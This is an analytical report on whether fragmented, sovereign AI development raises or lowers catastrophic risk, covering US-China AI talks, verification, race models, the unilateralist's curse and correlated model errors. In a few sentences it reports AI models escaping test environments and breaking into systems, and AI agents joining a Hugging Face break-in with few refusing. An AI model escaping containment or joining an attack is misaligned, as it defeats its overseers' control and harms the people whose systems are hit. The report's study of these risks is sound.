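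Political power is one argument for centralized governance. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so influential that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable body, and its treaties have sometimes worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged companies to switch to chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Governments didn't agree to phase those down until 2016.

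A central body should also be more efficient and easier to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements have separate meetings, reports and staff, and poorer countries can't afford to follow them all. Separate AI bodies would compete for the same few technical experts.

Central institutions, however, tend to be slow and brittle. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, which together is about as long as OpenAI has existed. A single body also gives lobbyists a single target, and if it fails, it may discredit better proposals. But a patchwork of institutions has a similar weakness, because powerful governments can afford to send people to every meeting and small ones can't.

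The other criterion that counts against a central body is the trade-off between breadth (wide membership) and depth (strict rules). Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. This weakened the deal for everyone, and the United States later left anyway. If there were several smaller treaties, a reluctant power could at least sign some of them.

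Forum shopping, in which governments move an issue to whichever body suits them, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialized agency and then to the WTO, over the objections of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines won a ban by leaving a stalled forum.

A central body can prevent contradictory policies, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one. For example, the GATT and many smaller trade agreements came together in the WTO, though it took decades.

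Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also warn that a new institution may solve the wrong problem if the real obstacle is geopolitical. Others have largely given up on a single body. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that many people expected overlapping institutions instead, and CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* advises against waiting for summits to produce global governance.

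### What two governments managed to agree

Talks between the United States and China are the best available test of that warning, because they require only one deal between two governments. If the number of parties were the main obstacle to coordination, the two countries should be able to agree on a lot.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the agreement promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States had proposed a system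 for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

The leaders met in Washington that week and agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also scheduled another AI dialogue for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Two months later, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence again but had not discussed a definition.

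Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety but didn't specify what the guardrails were, so it is thin evidence for a major agreement. Bessent was more specific in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which could be very different promises.

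On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump's position may be consistent, since a government can accept a few limits in a private deal with its main rival and still refuse rules that other countries help write.

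The United States and China went from a frozen dialogue to an incident channel and a military pledge in about six months, which is fast for diplomacy. But none of the published terms limits what a developer may train or release. The channel still seemed to be taking shape in late November, when Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) advertised a discussion of how the two countries were proceeding with it.

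Rivalry explains this shallowness better than fragmentation does. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on his experience as a US diplomat to describe past talks that turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. He adds that Chinese state media have accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* expects competition over hardware, military uses and talent to make each side suspicious of the other's intent. The United States tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterward that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

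Rivals can struggle to cooperate even within the same country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The two companies are based in the same city and are subject to the same laws.

Still, rivals do sometimes make deep agreements. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says Brookings' unofficial talks with Chinese experts have lasted because of "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since the United States and China both worry that AI could cause an escalation neither intends.

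The United States and China could set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents without revealing how their models work or slowing down. Suppose an American model escapes from a test, as OpenAI's did in the summer, and breaks into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government unless told otherwise. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes adapting an existing forum in which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists would join subgroups, and the two sides would review incidents together afterward.

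The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests going slightly further by sharing ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control.

### What could each side check?

A limit on training would require much more trust, or verification in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. Some promises, such as requiring human approval for drone strikes, are hard to verify because the result of a strike doesn't show whether a person approved it or how long they considered it.

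Large training runs leave more evidence. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak. If a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice, training a model with 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days takes about 29,000 chips. A data center that size draws tens of megawatts, so it is hard to hide. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools.

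*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, addresses this problem. Both Chinese and Western researchers contributed to it. The paper explains how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary ways to check them. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people such as auditors, proof-based verification on technical evidence, and infrastructure-based verification on chips and data centers. According to the paper, these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before governments can settle on practical arrangements.

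The technical evidence could come from a sealed computing environment like those proposed for testing closed models. An article in Lawfare suggests that the United States and China could use such methods to check each other's compliance with a treaty. For the rule on biological weapons, it might work like this:

1. The two governments agree on a test program.
2. The developer runs the program on its model inside a protected part of a chip.
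3. The chip signs the score, together with digital fingerprints of the program and the model.
4. The other government checks the signature and sees the score, but not the weights.

Some recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, can already do this kind of protected computing on a limited scale, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative thinks that with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for AI in data centers within a few years, even under pessimistic assumptions. For the most sensitive computations, they would first have to invest heavily in data center security.

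The signed score covers only the model the developer chose to test. To check for untested models elsewhere, governments would need to count chips, inspect sites and listen to employees. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, includes whistleblower protection among its methods and warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside oversight.

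Fragmentation does make global coordination harder. If Chinese developers move from Nvidia to Huawei chips, a verification system designed for Nvidia's hardware will need a Huawei counterpart, and the American and Chinese governments will each have to trust signatures from chips designed by a company in the other country. Two hardware families are manageable, but ten would take much more work. Sovereign data centers that use Nvidia chips are much more common, and they would add sites to inspect but no new kind of chip.

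### The UN, China's new organization and Britain's compact

Larger groups of governments have several competing plans. On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A single text would spare the UN's 193 members from negotiating separate deals across 18,528 possible pairs. US opposition is a bigger problem. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. A UN framework therefore faces a trade-off between breadth and depth, because it could leave out the country with the most powerful models or become weak enough for Washington to accept.

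China launched its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, China pitches it to developing countries as a way to share AI so that a few American companies don't dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Rivalry has created another forum, whose members have reason to see American safety proposals as a way of keeping them behind. The organization could become a useful hub for those countries, but it can't connect them to the leading American developers while the United States stays out.

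Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 is promising because it has only about 20 members but includes both the United States and China. Both countries had just signed G20 principles on emerging technologies before their September talks, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. But principles are much easier to agree on than independent checks, and the G20 works by consensus, so either country could remove whatever it disliked.

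These plans add to the Paris Call and the network of AI safety institutes. Small countries can't follow all of them closely, as Cihon and colleagues predicted. They also predicted that powerful states would choose the forum that suits them, and the United States and China have both done so. The United States prefers direct deals, while China prefers a body of its own. But merging the forums wouldn't change what either government is willing to accept.

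Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have begun with alerts, perhaps because a warning system needs the least verification.

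### Would a third stack help?

Some middle powers hope to avoid depending on either rival by building a "third stack" from open-source models and a variety of hardware. According to Stanford's program, this could work only if a coalition agreed on common standards for buying and using AI, so that its members could pool their purchasing power. The EU's plans for technological sovereignty follow a similar logic.

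Whether this would simplify bargaining depends on who would negotiate otherwise. If ten middle powers would otherwise negotiate separately alongside the United States and China, forming a bloc would cut the number of parties from 12 to three and the number of pairs from 66 to three, although the ten would still have to agree among themselves. If the United States and China would otherwise negotiate alone, adding the bloc would raise the number of pairs from one to three.

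The middle powers don't do much frontier training yet, so including their bloc in an agreement to limit it would mostly add another party to the negotiations. The bloc might still be worth including because it could offer data center inspections and refuse to host companies trying to escape the rules. Rules on testing products or reporting incidents would affect many more countries, so a bloc with common standards would save a lot of negotiation.

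The bloc would be hard to hold together because it would have many members with different interests, and rivalry gives outsiders a reason to exploit those differences. Each member would gain from the group's bargaining power but might gain more by accepting a good private offer, such as early access to American models. Stanford's program expects that Washington could see an independent stack as a threat to national security and make such offers to break up the bloc. It also warns that a country may be able to use its leverage, for example over minerals or energy, only once before AI companies find other suppliers.

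Middle powers could also make agreement easier without building their own AI stack. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) argues that governments gain influence by hosting the places where others meet, and gives the Southeast Asian group ASEAN as an example. ASEAN can work with the United States on technical standards, with China on its governance initiative and with India on infrastructure, without adopting any of their programs in full. As a host, it could help rivals find terms without asking for a veto over those terms, but it couldn't make them want a deal.

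## How could fragmentation raise catastrophic risk?

If governments can't agree on limits, each developer decides for itself how much danger to accept. Sovereign AI could increase the number of developers making that decision, and some would distrust the others. This might raise catastrophic risk, the chance of mass death or of humans permanently losing control, in several ways. Developers may neglect safety to win a race, or one may release a model that all the others would have held back. Governments may lose the ability to stop a dangerous project. People in one country may never hear about an accident in another that should have warned them.

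### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

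A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to reality, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose both teams choose safety s, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount d:

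1. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ.
2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The extra chance of winning is therefore worth dse/µ.
3. The team would have won half the time anyway. In those cases it now runs an extra risk d of disaster, which costs it d/2.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from a better chance of winning equals the loss from a higher risk of disaster. This happens at a safety level of s = µ/(2e), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, s is one half and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Both teams would do better if they agreed on complete safety, since each would still win half the time, but either could then gain by breaking the agreement.

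### When more teams make the race safer

With n teams, a team that doesn't cut safety wins only 1/n of the time, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Safety falls to µ/(en). In the example, five teams would face an 80 percent chance of disaster.

The effect of adding teams also depends on what they know. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
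|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

At µ = 5, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so all the risks are lower. If each team also knows only its own skill, five teams are safer than two, because only unskilled teams take risks and an unskilled team is less likely to beat four others than one.

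The table also suggests that ignorance is safest, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut its precautions. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes this result by adding luck, so that the country with the higher score doesn't always win. In its two-country model, knowing each other's skill is usually safer than knowing only one's own, because countries that find they are far apart in skill compete less. The earlier result returns when even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

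### Later models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts spending toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Above a certain number of companies, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them anyway, so "they may as well participate", as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026).

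In some circumstances, however, a cautious public project can make the race safer, partly because private competitors respond by slowing down. An additional national developer could therefore reduce risk if its government really put safety ahead of speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives every lab its own chips, so a new lab adds computing power. Waiting gives safety research time to catch up, but a lab that waits alone is less likely to win a commercial prize. With N equal labs, each slows down only if another month of delay would reduce the accumulated danger by at least

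Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start helps, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even though π shrinks.

With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. It would be 0.25 percent if all the labs were bound by the same rule. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

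None of these figures is a forecast. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, so the direction of the change is more informative than the levels. If every new lab brings its own danger, however, labs may put less of their computing power into research as more of them join. Total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model fits sovereign AI better if national projects compete for a fixed supply of chips, while Gan's fits better if those projects lead to more chips and data centers.

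In both models, developers choose a strategy once and cannot change it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The companies race when disaster is unlikely. When it is likely enough, racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. If a government fears ruin more than losing the race, pausing can be its best choice out of pure self-interest.

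Danger can therefore produce restraint without a treaty. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. They study only two companies, so the result may not hold with more.

### Do national projects join the race?

Most national AI projects are too far behind the leading developers to win a race against them. AI Singapore, for example, adapts a model that Alibaba has already released, and neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has any reason to cut safety testing to stay ahead of AI Singapore. Chatham House describes the United States and China as "crowding the frontier" and thinks middle powers must rely on other strengths, such as skilled people and research.

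*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, helps show which followers in a technology race are dangerous. In its model, a country that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A hostile country that is fairly close behind may use the technology anyway, because cutting corners gives it a real chance to win. On this view, China's leading developers matter a great deal for the race, while Singapore's hardly matter.

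That could change if middle powers followed Leicht's advice in *The Moonshot*. He argues that a country wanting real sovereignty has to compete at the frontier and that anything less is "sovereignty theatre", but he also expects middle powers to find competing there very difficult.

A harder objection is that a dangerous race needs only two participants. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races already under way, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats only the United States and China as main players. If those two countries are already racing, a dozen small national models may add almost no risk.

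Fragmentation could still make a two-way race more dangerous by increasing hostility between the rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ = 1 and no knowledge of skill, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 33 percent, while raising enmity to 1 between two teams raises it to 50 percent. Chip controls and bans on each other's products may therefore matter more than the number of national models, if they make each side more afraid of the other's success. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too.

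### What people and companies do under pressure

Direct evidence on these models is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe, move one and a half steps and earn more. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

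The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, or that a person's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. But a player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly doubled when their opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the strength of this result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis.

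The experiment gives some support to the idea that competitors copy each other's recklessness, but this support is limited because the researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions had failed. The experiment also did not test the effect of adding competitors, since there were always two. The risk fell only on the player who took it, as in the earlier race model *To regulate or not* (2019), whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who had been careful.

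Companies' behavior is more relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their safety promises since 2025, as the racing mechanism would predict. But both companies are American, so this is much stronger evidence about competition in general than about national fragmentation.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can encourage safety even when developers compete, so competition's effect on safety has to be shown case by case. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American developers supported slowing down. Later that month, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It shows that rivals can agree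 on some safety work, but all six signers are American, so a company that fears DeepSeek will catch up still has the same reason to hurry.

### One bad release among many

Developers in a race take risks to win, but the "unilateralist's curse" can lead to disaster even if every developer wants what is best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take some action alone. The action would do more harm than good, but each member can only estimate its value. Even if most members judge correctly and hold back, one who overestimates the value can cause the harm by acting.

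Suppose several developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each must decide whether to publish the weights. If each of n developers independently has probability p of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance, p, of misjudging a harmful action and taking it, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five developers and 88 percent with twenty, even though each developer is as careful in the larger group. Bostrom and colleagues calculate p from how harmful the action is and how large people's errors in judging it are. In one of their examples, each member of a group has about a 16 percent chance of misjudging the action, so the chance that at least one of four members does is about 50 percent.

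Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all had kept the secret. Then staff at an American magazine, The Progressive, pieced the design together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

The unilateralist's curse is worse for actions nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that there isn't even a way to ensure every copy gets safety updates.

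The calculation is only as accurate as its value for n. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few organizations can afford to train a frontier model. If twenty countries have national models but only three developers could release something dangerous enough, n is three and the chance is 27 percent. A team that adapts a published model adds to n only if its changes create a new danger, for example by training the model on information about viruses.

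Still, more than one developer seems able to make this kind of decision. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biological knowledge that OpenAI ran before publishing its gpt-oss model in August 2025. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The test shows that developers in two countries could publish models close to the frontier in a sensitive subject, though it doesn't show that any of these releases was a mistake.

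Developers also don't judge independently, because they read each other's safety reports and use many of the same tests. Suppose that half the time all twenty rely on one shared test and are right or wrong together, and the other half they judge separately. The chance of a bad release then falls from 88 to 49 percent. Developers with the same aims can also correct for the curse without talking. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a member of a group of four should act only if the action seems worth at least one standard deviation more than doing nothing. In a group of two, about half a standard deviation is enough.

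The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points to people who did good by defying those around them, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of going along with the group might not have improved history overall. But cases like Tubman's tell us little about publishing a model that could help kill millions, where one mistake could outweigh many successes.

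Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that institutions often keep one person's mistake from doing much damage. For example, a chemist can pass along a drug that may be harmful, because years of trials will follow. He thinks the unilateralist's curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI meets all three conditions. National regulation has improved since he wrote, but a release in the least careful country still reaches all the others.

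Companies and governments also have their own interests. The formula still applies if a developer publishes a dangerous model for money or prestige, but the remedies change. Sharing evidence can correct an honest mistake, but it may take a law to stop a developer that benefits from publishing.

### Fewer places to stop a project

A government can stop a dangerous project most easily if the project depends on something only one supplier provides. The US order on Fable took the model offline worldwide within hours because Anthropic held the weights. A similar order could not have taken the copy of Qwen in Singapore offline.

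Suppose a reckless developer needs thousands of advanced chips, and each supplier has a 90 percent chance of refusing to sell when governments ask. Governments stop the project 90 percent of the time if there is one supplier, 73 percent if there are three, and 59 percent if there are five. The rate falls because the developer needs only one willing seller.

Chatham House (2026) expects military spending and worries about dependence to lead more countries to develop their own AI, which would make it harder for one or two countries to dominate the supply chain. It also expects countries to develop "chokepoints" of their own. A substitute for Nvidia's chips would provide another way around a ban, but if a country became the only source of some other essential part, as the Netherlands is for the most advanced chipmaking machines, one more government could stop a project.

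For now, most national projects depend on foreign chips or base models, so many of these control points still exist. Training a frontier model also takes a large data center, which is hard to hide. The mechanism is strongest for already published models and weakest for new frontier training. It will matter more if Huawei can supply enough chips for other countries' frontier projects as well as China's.

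It also assumes that whoever controls the supply will use that power to prevent catastrophes. In the Fable case, Anthropic's tests suggested that much weaker models could do what had alarmed the government. Using the power can also weaken it, because customers then look for suppliers that nobody can cut off. Leicht argues for national frontier models partly because the United States now seems unreliable.

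Some researchers would concentrate control instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models at a single site, with several parties sharing the decisions. That would reduce the number of competing projects among the allies and might make it easier to stop one. But China would still be outside the arrangement and might respond by speeding up its own project.

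### Warnings that stay at home

An accident can make everyone safer if other developers learn what caused it. Suppose three groups of countries use AI systems with the same flaw, and each accident has a 2 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe. The total chance is 2 percent if all three fix the flaw after the first accident, but about 6 percent if each learns only from its own accident.

Fragmentation can also keep safety methods from spreading. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A country that missed a year of research done elsewhere would therefore face almost three times the danger at the same level of capability. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they illustrate why a capable developer with outdated safety methods would be worrying.

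Rivalry gives people reasons to keep quiet about accidents, because a report may reveal what a new model can do, how a company trains it or where its defenses are weak. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing encourages secrecy, which also makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

Much safety knowledge already crosses borders, however. Researchers publish papers and testing software, and anyone can study an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disclosed their models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, so developers in Beijing could read about them as easily as developers in London. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide accidents from competitors in their own country. National borders mostly limit the sharing of details that companies don't publish, such as how a model got out of a test environment.

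There is less evidence that fragmentation keeps warnings from reaching people than that it encourages racing. The experiment and the companies' weaker promises are only about how much risk people accept. A good test would be to count accidents whose cause was already known in another country, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

Sharing safety methods may also help less than expected, because developers can use the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their original speed. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same problem between countries, and in some cases the extra risk-taking cancels the whole benefit.

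One answer, described in the GovAI paper *The IAEA Solution*, is for the leading country to share some of its technical discoveries if the country behind it agrees not to pursue a risky technology. Each side keeps its promise only as long as the deal benefits it, which depends partly on how large the lead is. The incident channel between the United States and China is much more modest. The two countries could use it to warn each other about an escaped model, but neither has to give up a project in return.

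## How could fragmentation lower catastrophic risk?

Each additional AI developer could make a disastrous mistake, but using a variety of systems can limit how many people a mistake affects. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgeries in many countries. China had little trouble because few organizations there used CrowdStrike's software.

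If countries ran different AI systems, a flaw in one of them might cause damage in only one place. Rival powers may also keep one another from seizing control, duplicated work may slow dangerous progress, and a country with its own AI may be better able to defend itself.

### One flaw in many systems

A common-mode failure occurs when one flaw makes many systems fail together because they share a component, method or supplier. Suppose five countries use the same AI model to balance supply and demand on their power grids. If the model errs during an unusual heat wave, all five could have blackouts at once, and none could send electricity to the others.

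A related idea from research on hiring and lending is algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone uses the same algorithm for the same kind of decision. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can leave people worse off overall even if it beats every alternative (*When Shippers Become Algorithms*, 2026). For example, employers who share an algorithm all mistakenly reject the same good candidates. Raghavan now thinks critics have overstated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Hedden doubt that monoculture makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and they find the remaining objections real but not decisive. Their argument is about fairness to individuals, so it does little to settle whether five power grids should share a model.

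Teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program for deciding when to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification without talking to each other, but their programs failed on the same test cases much more often than would be expected by chance.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. At least two of the 48 programs failed on the same test case in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

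### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Several recent studies have measured how often language models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models to judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three American models.

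| Study | Models | Task | Shared errors | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer 42% of the time | 13% by chance |
| Kim and colleagues | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
| Kohli | 9 | 1,000 pairs of sentences | All nine wrong on 5.1% | Under 0.1% if independent |
| Chen | 67 | 330 math problems | All 67 wrong on 5.2% | 2.3% predicted from pairs of models |
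| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 568 forecasts | Error correlation of 0.77 | 0.1 to 0.3 among people |

Kohli also estimated how many independent opinions the nine judges were worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they count as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 2.6.

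Some questions are hard for everyone, so some shared errors are to be expected. Kohli accounted for this by measuring each question's difficulty from the answers of 100 people. Difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Multiple-choice tests may hide shared failures because a model can guess correctly. Chen found no multiple-choice science question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, they all failed the same ten. People mostly use chatbots and agents for open-ended work, so the second result is probably the better guide to shared failures in practice.

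More accurate models also shared more of their errors in Kim and colleagues' data, even when they came from different companies. Choosing models for their differences reduces errors only modestly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used responses from 38 models to pick groups of five that seemed to produce their answers in different ways. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain was small partly because the models had so little diversity.

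They also point to the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took part and few refused. Having many copies of an AI offers little protection if they all make the same bad decision.

### Does a model's country matter?

None of these studies compares pairs of models from the same country with pairs from different countries, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison. The available clues suggest that country matters little. In Kohli's panel, the pair with the most similar errors was American (Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.60), but so was the pair with the least similar errors (Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, at 0.16). France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.56, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models.

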